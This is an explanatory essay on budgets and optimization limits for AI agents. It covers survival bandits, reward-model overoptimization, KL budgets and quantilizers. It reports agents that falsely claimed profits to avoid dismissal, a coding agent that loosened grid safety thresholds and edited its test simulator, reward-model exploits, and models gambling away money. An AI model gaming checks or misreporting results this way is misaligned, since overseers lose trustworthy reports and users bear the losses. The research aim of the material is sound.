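Excessive caution is a particular risk when an agent is rewarded only for finishing a long task. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied a router, a small model that chooses whether GPT-4.1 or the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini handles each step of a task. A task typically takes about 20 steps, and the router gets feedback only at the end, when the task has succeeded or failed.

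They argue that training such a router with a strict budget can make it choose the cheap model every time. Early in training, most attempts fail, so the training signal reflects the large model's cost but little of its benefit. If the multiplier rises before the router learns to succeed, the easiest way to cut costs is to stop using the large model. The router then gets no training data from attempts in which the large model would have made the difference, so it can't learn that the extra cost is worthwhile.

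Zhang and colleagues did not test this theoretical argument by training a router under a strict budget, but their experiments that penalized cost give it some support. On two of three sets of tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as choosing models at random. On another set, removing a bonus for solving hard tasks led the router to save money instead of attempting them.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting from examples of successful attempts that used few resources. During further training, they compared new attempts with these examples, so a failure that used few resources could not look good merely because the other attempts also failed. They imposed strict caps only after training, by blocking the large model once the router had used its allowance.

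A penalty chosen during training did not suit every cap. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with the average number of calls to the large model in parentheses. The small model alone succeeded 40 percent of the time.

| Router | Cap of 5 calls | Cap of 10 calls | Cap of 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a low price | 48.0% (5.0) | 54.5% (9.8) | 60.0% (13.8) |
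| Trained with a high price | 54.2% (4.8) | 56.6% (7.5) | 55.5% (8.3) |
| Large model first, until the cap | 49.5% (5.0) | 51.0% (9.2) | 54.5% (12.9) |

With a cap of 5, the low-price router did slightly worse than using the large model first. With a cap of 15, the high-price router left almost half its allowance unused, although the low-price router's results show that more calls could have raised its success rate. Both routers' instructions included the remaining budget, but neither router had learned during training to use that information.

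## Budgets that end the task when they run out

The router kept running on the small model after it had used up its calls to the large one. Other budgets stop the agent altogether. A trading program that loses all its capital cannot place another trade, and a user who loses patience with an assistant ends the conversation. An agent that would lose future rewards if stopped has a reason to be careful. But if someone else bears any loss larger than the budget, the agent also has a reason to gamble.

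In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) work out which of these reasons prevails. They build on the survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among uncertain options and must stop for good when its budget runs out.

### The survival model

The agent has a fixed number of rounds and a positive starting budget. In each round it takes an action and receives a reward R, which may be negative. The budget b changes by the same amount, but it cannot fall below zero:

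bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, R).

When its budget runs out, the agent stops and earns nothing more. It maximizes the expected sum of its clipped rewards, max(−b, R), where b is the budget and R is the reward before clipping. With a budget of 10, losses of 20 and 100 both count as a loss of 10. This is a form of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose their investment in a company but do not have to pay its debts.

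If vₜ(b) is the expected total from round t onward with a budget of b, then

vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) vₜ₊₁(b′),

where E means the expected value and the sum runs over every positive budget b′ that the agent might have after this round. The expected clipped reward is the limited-liability term. It favors gambles, because gains count in full and losses count only up to the budget. The sum is the survival term. It favors caution, because an agent that goes broke gets none of the future rewards. The designer has not asked for caution or for gambling, only for the highest total.

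Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this agent never needs to randomize, though its best action can change with the budget and the number of rounds left. An agent with a limit only on its average resource use may need to randomize.

### An assistant with an impatient user

In the main example, an assistant receives a reward of 10 when the user is satisfied, 1 when neutral, −20 when dissatisfied and −100 when very dissatisfied. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it reaches zero.

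Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90 percent of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise, so its expected reward is 9 − 2 = 7. An extreme, very detailed answer satisfies the user 95 percent of the time but leaves them very dissatisfied otherwise, so its expected reward is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

If one round is left and the budget is 10, the assistant loses only 10 in either bad outcome. The moderate answer is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the extreme answer 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. The table shows the same calculation for other budgets.

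| Budget with one round left | Asking for detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

The extreme answer is better for the assistant than the moderate one at any budget below 50. At a budget of 10, it is also less likely to end the conversation, because it goes wrong half as often. It is dangerous because the loss is large when it does go wrong, and most of that loss falls on the user.

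### How budget and time change the choice

With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call risk neutrality. A budget is always large enough if it equals the largest possible gain or loss multiplied by the number of rounds left, because no run of losses can then exceed it. The budget needed for risk neutrality therefore shrinks as fewer rounds remain.

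With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent tends toward caution. The theorem concerns an action that gives the best chance of surviving the next round. The agent chooses it if its advantage in survival probability is at least

(immediate reward given up + spread in future value) / highest future value,

where the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest future values among the positive budgets. Future value grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The spread may grow more slowly, because an agent that survives can rebuild its budget. If so, even a small survival advantage is eventually enough. A similar theorem covers the chance of surviving all the remaining rounds.

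When the agent has a small budget and few rounds left, it gambles. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain, counting bad outcomes as zero, if that action's lead over the alternatives is large enough compared with the remaining budget and the future value at stake, which is zero in the last round.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and can be very conservative. With one round left, the gambling theorem guarantees the extreme answer only for budgets up to 0.5, while the direct calculation gives that answer for budgets up to 50. The theorems therefore describe the direction of the effect better than they predict the budget at which behavior changes.

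A coin game from the same paper shows the change more exactly. A silver coin always pays $1. A gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average. The agent starts with $1. The table gives the agent's expected final balance after each first choice, assuming it plays optimally afterward.

| Rounds in the game | Silver coin first | Gold coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
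| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 5 | $7.63 | $7.72 |
| 8 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

The gold coin looks good in a short game because a losing flip costs the agent only its last dollar. If an owner has to pay the other $9, the agent's best plan for three rounds leaves the owner with an average of $1.25, whereas flipping the silver coin three times would have left $4.

### Why heavier penalties fail

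A designer can't make the extreme answer less attractive by raising the penalty for its bad outcome if the budget is already smaller than the penalty. With a budget of 10, the assistant loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or a million, so the extreme answer is still worth 9. The penalty matters only when the budget is large enough to cover more of it, and with a budget that large, the assistant may already prefer the moderate answer.

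Rewarding a safe alternative can prevent an unwanted action. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant will ask for more detail if the designer raises the reward for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such an increase exists whenever the safe action and the unwanted action have no possible outcomes in common.

They conclude that if the assistant could not ask for detail, no change to the rewards would reliably prevent the extreme answer at low budgets. A bonus for satisfied users would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies users more often. In the last round, the designer could make the moderate answer better by giving a positive reward for ordinary dissatisfaction, but this is a poor solution because it rewards the assistant for answers that users dislike.

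The designer can also make the agent plan further ahead, so that survival is worth more. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the future value divided by the safer action's survival advantage. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer once it plans between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. It then asks for detail while its budget is low, which is worth 1 to the user, compared with 7 for a moderate answer. A longer horizon can therefore make a harmful assistant unhelpful instead. A larger budget avoids both problems if someone can provide it.

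Lawyers call this difficulty the judgment-proof problem. A person or company without enough assets to compensate victims has too little reason to avoid large accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for developers of advanced AI, explains that compulsory insurance can help by turning a rare, unpayable loss into regular premiums that depend on the risk. The insurance must be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against losses it will never have to pay.

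The assistant example shows why this could work. With a budget of 10, the expected loss beyond the budget is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 for the extreme answer and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the moderate one. If the designer subtracts each answer's amount from the assistant's objective whenever the assistant chooses that answer, the two answers are again worth 4.5 and 7. But the designer has to know which answer the assistant chose and how likely each is to go wrong. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the designer can reward only outcomes, so their model rules out this remedy.

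### Bold play

Gambling theory has an older example of a rational agent that takes extreme risks. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage consider a gambler who wants to reach a target fortune and can stake any part of their money on each even-money bet. If the chance of winning each bet is below one-half, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

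Suppose the gambler has $25, needs $100 and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 38. Under bold play, the gambler stakes $25 and then $50 and has to win both bets, which has about a 22 percent chance. Staking $1 at a time reduces the chance of reaching $100 to about 0.03 percent. Each dollar staked loses money on average, so the gambler does better by making a few large bets than by exposing money to the casino's advantage hundreds of times.

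A time limit does not necessarily change this. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play remains optimal with limited playing time if the chance of winning is at most one-half and a win pays no more than the stake. By contrast, Dubins (1998) proves in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* that making the smallest possible bets is optimal if the chance of winning is never below one-half.

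When stakes are limited, betting as much as the rules allow is still optimal if the limit is the target divided by a whole number, but not always for other limits, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*.

The gambler takes bad bets for a different reason than the agent in the survival model. Bold play never leaves a debt, but any fortune short of the target is worth nothing to the gambler. A gambler who wanted the highest expected fortune would refuse to play. The agent with the gold coin wants the highest expected balance, and it gambles because someone else bears part of the loss. Insuring against unpaid losses would stop that agent, but stopping the gambler would require changing the gambler's objective.

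### Do firms near bankruptcy gamble?

A nearly insolvent firm may take large risks to save itself, which economists call "gambling for resurrection." The shareholders keep the profit if a bet succeeds, but if it fails they lose little more than they would have lost anyway, and creditors or taxpayers bear the rest. The firm's capital corresponds to the agent's budget.

In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) looked for this behavior among US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods with waves of bank failures. They counted a bank as distressed if it ranked in the lowest tenth of banks for both its capital relative to assets and the losses it could absorb, given how much its earnings varied.

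On average, distressed banks became more cautious rather than gambling. Over the next year, they raised their capital by about 0.80 percent of assets in the earlier period and 0.55 percent in the later one. They also cut dividends, slowed lending and lowered the interest rates they offered to depositors, and several measures of their risk fell.

Regulators restrict what weak banks can do, so the results do not show how these banks would have behaved otherwise. But the pattern was similar in both periods despite large changes in regulation, and Ben-David and colleagues infer that other forces also discourage gambling. One is franchise value, the profit that a bank expects from staying in business, which corresponds closely to the survival term. In a model by Varraso (2025), banks with little capital take less interest-rate risk to protect their franchise value, even though deposit insurance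 gives them a reason to take more.

An average can also hide a minority of banks that gamble. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study that fits the gambling account, in which Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007. The survival model allows for both cautious banks and gamblers, because a bank with profitable years ahead has more to protect than one that expects to close soon.

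### How far do the assumptions reach?

The model has a single budget, measured in the same quantity as the agent's objective. This describes a trader's capital better than it describes most limits on software agents. An agent that runs out of tokens loses the chance to earn more, so the survival term still applies. But running out of tokens does not by itself reduce the penalty for harm the agent has already caused. The incentive to gamble arises only if reaching the limit also limits the losses counted in the objective.

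The agent in the survival model also knows the probability of every outcome. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the agent has to learn these probabilities by trying options, which can use up its budget. The paper also points out that if every option would lead to certain ruin if repeated forever, so would every strategy, and caution could only delay ruin. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) also has unknown rewards, but it adds an explicit aversion to ruin to the agent's objective. Its agent is cautious partly because of that aversion, whereas caution in the survival model follows from the rules alone.

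The model also assumes that the budget is measured honestly. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) told AI agents that they would be dismissed if the company had consecutive losses. All four language models they tested sometimes reported false profits.

Finally, the agent is perfectly rational. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that an agent with little ability to reason may fail to see the advantage of gambling, so a more capable one could behave worse near the end of a task. Mistakes can also make an agent gamble when it has no good reason to.

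### Tests on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues had five language models play the coin game with a budget of $1 and an instruction to maximize expected returns. In the ten-round game, all five chose the silver coin first. In the three-round game, the reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. When prompted to answer quickly, the reasoning models switched to silver.

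When given time to think, the reasoning models always made the choice the theory predicts, but the researchers present these results as an illustration, not a statistical test. The prompt also specified that play would stop if the money ran out, but not whether the player would still owe the rest of a $10 loss. GPT-4o counted the whole loss, and silver is the correct choice under that interpretation. The models may therefore have differed in how they interpreted the rules as well as in how well they reasoned.

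A correct choice can also come from a faulty calculation. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a losing flip as −$10, although the player had only $1 to lose. The same model had limited the loss correctly in the three-round game. It therefore put the expected gain from starting with gold at $4.50 instead of $9. Silver is worth $10, more than either figure, so the error did not change the model's choice.

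A later test found more caution than gambling when models had fewer poker chips, and no general "last-stand" response. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker and cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often at 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

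This is consistent with the survival model, because poker lacks the features that make gambling worthwhile. A player with 100 chips can lose only 100, but can also win at most 100 from each opponent. The models also were not told how many hands remained, so they could not base their play on how close the end was.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) used a simulated world in which agents die when their energy runs out. One agent with little energy attacked another, reasoning that staying still would only use up what it had left. But three larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always carried out their assigned task despite the risk of dying. The survival term predicts caution only if the agent's objective includes what it could do later, and an agent told to complete one task may not have such an objective.

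*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports gambling that limited liability cannot explain. Six models started with $100 and played a slot machine on which they lost, on average, 10 percent of each bet. They could not leave debts for anyone else to pay, so a model maximizing its expected balance should have stopped at once. With bets fixed at $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1 percent of games. When the models could choose any bet from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 percent of games, depending on the model.

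Larger bets were only part of the cause. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went bankrupt 2 percent of the time with a fixed $70 bet and 5 percent of the time when it chose one bet of up to $70 and had to keep it. When it could choose a new bet each round under the same cap, it went bankrupt 85 percent of the time. It usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet.

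## Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

An agent with limits on money, hours or losses can still search for the highest-scoring plan within those limits. A limit on optimization pressure restricts the search itself, or the training that shapes the agent. The case for improving safety is strongest for this kind of limit. For example, stopping the recommender partway would have led to the best possible state.

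### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down when someone tries to use it as a means of control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people usually take it to mean that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height would suggest. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, another agent manipulates the proxy. In the extremal form, strong optimization leads to options unlike those people considered when they judged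 the proxy reliable. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, because it never reaches those options.

The regressional form cannot explain why more optimization would do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy equal to the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true value, an option that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true value 1 point above average. A higher proxy score therefore still means a higher expected true value.

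The true value falls only if its relationship to the score changes at high scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to judge answers from data in which longer answers are better. A language model trained to get high scores from this program will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated networks of up to 512 states. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard. Across 30,400 data points, this happened in 19.3 percent of cases, even though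 none of the proxies was designed to fail. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it does not estimate the rate in real systems.

Their explanation is geometric. Training moves through the polytope of occupancy measures in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Both rewards rise as long as the path stays inside the polytope and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

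The ten-hour agent shows the same effect. Suppose its proxy is 3x + 2y, as before, but its owner's true reward is 2x + 3y. Starting from no work, the steepest route adds three hours of the first activity for every two of the second. Both rewards rise until the agent reaches (6, 4), where the ten hours run out. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by shifting hours from the second activity to the first. If it shifts them all, ending at (10, 0), the proxy rises from 26 to 30 while the true reward falls from 24 to 20.

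The decline in true reward therefore begins when a constraint starts to bind. After each later turn, the proxy rises more slowly than before, so true reward is more likely to fall as optimization pressure increases. This risk is smaller when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

### The cost of stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into an early-stopping rule. The designers choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. If the actual angle is no larger than θ, the true reward never falls before training stops.

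In the ten-hour example, the angle is about 23 degrees. The steepest gain is 3.6 per unit of distance, so the threshold is 1.4. Along the edge, the proxy gains 0.7 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the agent at (6, 4).

The rule is pessimistic because a designer who knows only the angle cannot tell which reward within it is the true one, so the rule has to guard against all of them. If the owner's true reward had been 3.5x + 0.7y, which lies at about the same angle from the proxy but on the other side, continuing to (10, 0) would have raised it from 23.8 to 35.

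In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designers underestimate the angle θ, the result can be as bad as optimizing without a limit.

### Goldilocks' Law

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents far more capable than those in small grids. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still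 passes.

The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. One is the performance of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes, which the paper likens to leaving things as they are. The other is the performance of a very capable agent that maximizes an objective unrelated to those wishes.

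According to the paper's main theorem, a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward for an agent to maximize the proxy fully without catastrophe. Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and D is a KL divergence that grows as good outcomes become rarer.

The size of this minimum depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose catastrophe means an average true reward below 0.5, an agent with an unrelated objective averages 0.01, and p is one in a billion. The minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount needed to be prohibitive because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent would need a list of millions or billions of them in case the first ones proved unattainable.

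The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. An extension allows groups of outcomes with identical values, but real reward models generalize in more complicated ways.

Marklund and colleagues' other result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. It then maximizes β times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that mixture, where β is the optimization pressure. (They write β as λ, which here already denotes a multiplier.) Some proxy and some positive β together do better than the best uninformed policy, however little information the designer can convey.

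The condition is that, with some probability, the policies in the starting mixture differ in true value once the real environment and reward are known. Otherwise, favoring one policy over another would gain nothing.

As the optimization pressure β rises from zero, the average true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy value and true value across the starting mixture. So optimizing any proxy that is positively correlated with true value in that mixture will help at first.

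Goldilocks' Law proves only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. A designer who already has a proxy cannot use it to conclude that the proxy has a useful range of pressures, or to find where that range ends.

### A budget for changing a model

For language models, developers usually measure optimization pressure by the KL divergence from the original model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a limit or penalty that keeps it close to the original.

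If the original model produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model with probability π(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To maximize the expected score r within a budget of K nats, we can use the Lagrangian again, with a multiplier λ on the KL limit. Setting its derivative to zero gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(βr(y)), where β = 1/λ.

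The shadow price of the budget is therefore 1/β. A larger budget permits a higher β, and each further nat adds less.

This solution tilts the original distribution toward high-scoring outputs and away from low-scoring ones. Any output that was possible before remains possible, so this is not a corner solution.

Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer 90 percent of the time, a useful one 9 percent of the time, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model 1 percent of the time. The three answers have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and true values of 0, 1 and −1.

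| Pressure β | Ordinary | Useful | Exploit | KL used (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 2.49 | 1.46 | −0.33 |

The true value peaks at a β of about 1.2. Beyond that point, the exploit gains probability faster than the useful answer does. Raising the KL budget improves this model at first but eventually ruins it, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

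### Overoptimization in language models

Gao and colleagues measured such curves in language models of the GPT-3 series. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels for pairs of responses, called gold labels, to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimized against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n uses log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 6 nats for a thousand responses.

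The gold score first rose and then fell. It closely followed d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Developers can also use these formulas to estimate their room for error. Under best-of-n, the gold score falls back to its starting value once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the score's peak. Under reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

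Larger proxies and more data raised gold scores and reduced their decline, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The experiments also showed weaknesses in KL divergence as a measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget.

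Penalizing KL divergence during training did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It only made training settle closer to that model, much as early stopping would, although this result may depend on the training settings.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

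Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

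where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), a larger budget no longer raises this ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, but √log M fitted significantly better for the larger proxies.

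Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to justify strong optimization. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. If p is close to 1, the budget the data can support also only doubles.

### How rare outputs fit inside a small budget

Aouad and colleagues' ceiling depends on rewards being normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL budget can fail completely if errors in the proxy have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

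The weakness comes from the logarithm in the KL formula. Suppose an output has a base probability of q, and training raises it to α while scaling down all the others evenly. The cost is

α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1 percent adds only about 0.082 nats of KL divergence, and raising it from one in a trillion adds only 0.22 nats. If the proxy mistakenly gives that output a score of a million, the average proxy score rises by about 10,000, while the true value may not improve.

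When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve any average score within any positive KL budget by shifting probability far enough into the tail. Suppose the original policy has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x, for x of at least 1. Raising the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds about 15 to the average score and uses 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scoring above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but uses only 0.0003 nats.

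With normally distributed scores, the same strategy uses more of the KL budget as it targets more extreme scores, because the probability of reaching a score falls much faster than the score rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores have a light tail, a finite KL budget permits only a finite gain in proxy score, and that this gain shrinks to zero as the budget does.

That prevents runaway proxy scores but does not guarantee a good outcome. To guarantee one, Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of the true value. If both have light tails and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

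Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from options in that range with large errors. As the required score rises, the average true value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because options near the top of the range need slightly less error to reach that score. With either limit, stronger selection soon stops helping.

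They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on randomly sampled text were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring sequences found some, but the original language model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so heavier tails could exist in the rest.

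If reward models do have light tails, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. A KL budget would then keep the model from getting extremely high false scores but would not prevent an ordinary decline in quality.

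Capping the reward also removes heavy tails, but it can distort the objective. Trading profits really do have heavy tails, and the largest losses matter most. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss, the agent has no reason to keep a loss from growing past that point.

### Would another distance measure help?

One response is to keep the budget but change what it measures. A KL limit usually compares the actions that two policies take in each state. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the policies visit each state instead, since a small difference in actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when it compares visits to states.

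The chi-squared divergence, which has no logarithm, penalizes making rare outputs more likely much more heavily. It is the sum of (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y) over all outputs, so raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1 percent adds about 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average score is at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the original scores. A small budget therefore allows only a small gain even for some heavy-tailed scores, including those in the 1/x³ example. The inequality gives no such guarantee if the variance is infinite.

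However, no choice of measure makes strong optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold, with no distance limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it would be without any selection, because the highest scores are almost entirely due to error.

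### Quantilizers

A more direct approach limits how much more likely any single action can become. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for an agent called a quantilizer. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping those actions' relative probabilities.

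No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution. At q = 0.01, for example, an expected harm of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.1. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

A quantilizer can limit rare actions much more tightly than a KL budget does. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer diverges from its base distribution by at most 4.6 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could take that action 38 percent of the time.

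According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep harm within this bound. Each action can have at most 1/q times its base probability, so the best plan gives the highest-ranked action its maximum, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one. The linear agent reached each cap before moving to the next activity for the same reason. A quantilizer's plan is therefore also a corner solution, but the caps force it to spread probability across actions.

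In the example with ordinary, useful and exploitative answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives a useful answer 90 percent of the time and exploits the flaw 10 percent of the time. Its average true value is 0.8, far above the best that any exponential tilt achieved. At q = 0.02 it exploits the flaw half the time, and the average falls to 0. At q = 0.01 it always exploits the flaw, and the average is −1.

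Demski and Garrabrant object to this sensitivity because lowering q appears to improve performance while it raises the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. In principle, designers can calculate q from the overestimate they can tolerate. If the proxy's average error under the base distribution is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates the value of its chosen action by at most c/q on average, so a tolerance of r gives q = c/r. But designers need a trustworthy base distribution and an estimate of c, and it is unclear where either would come from.

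The bound can also be too loose to be reassuring. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have a one-in-ten chance. Repeated decisions make this worse. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, quantilizing each choice separately at q = 0.1 could make the sequence a thousand times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

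How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An output can be chosen only if it is among the model's n samples, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most n. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell under best-of-n. This is because the guarantee limits how much likelier a rare output becomes, but many slightly worse answers can lower the average even if none is rare.

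## Limits on how much a learned model may compute

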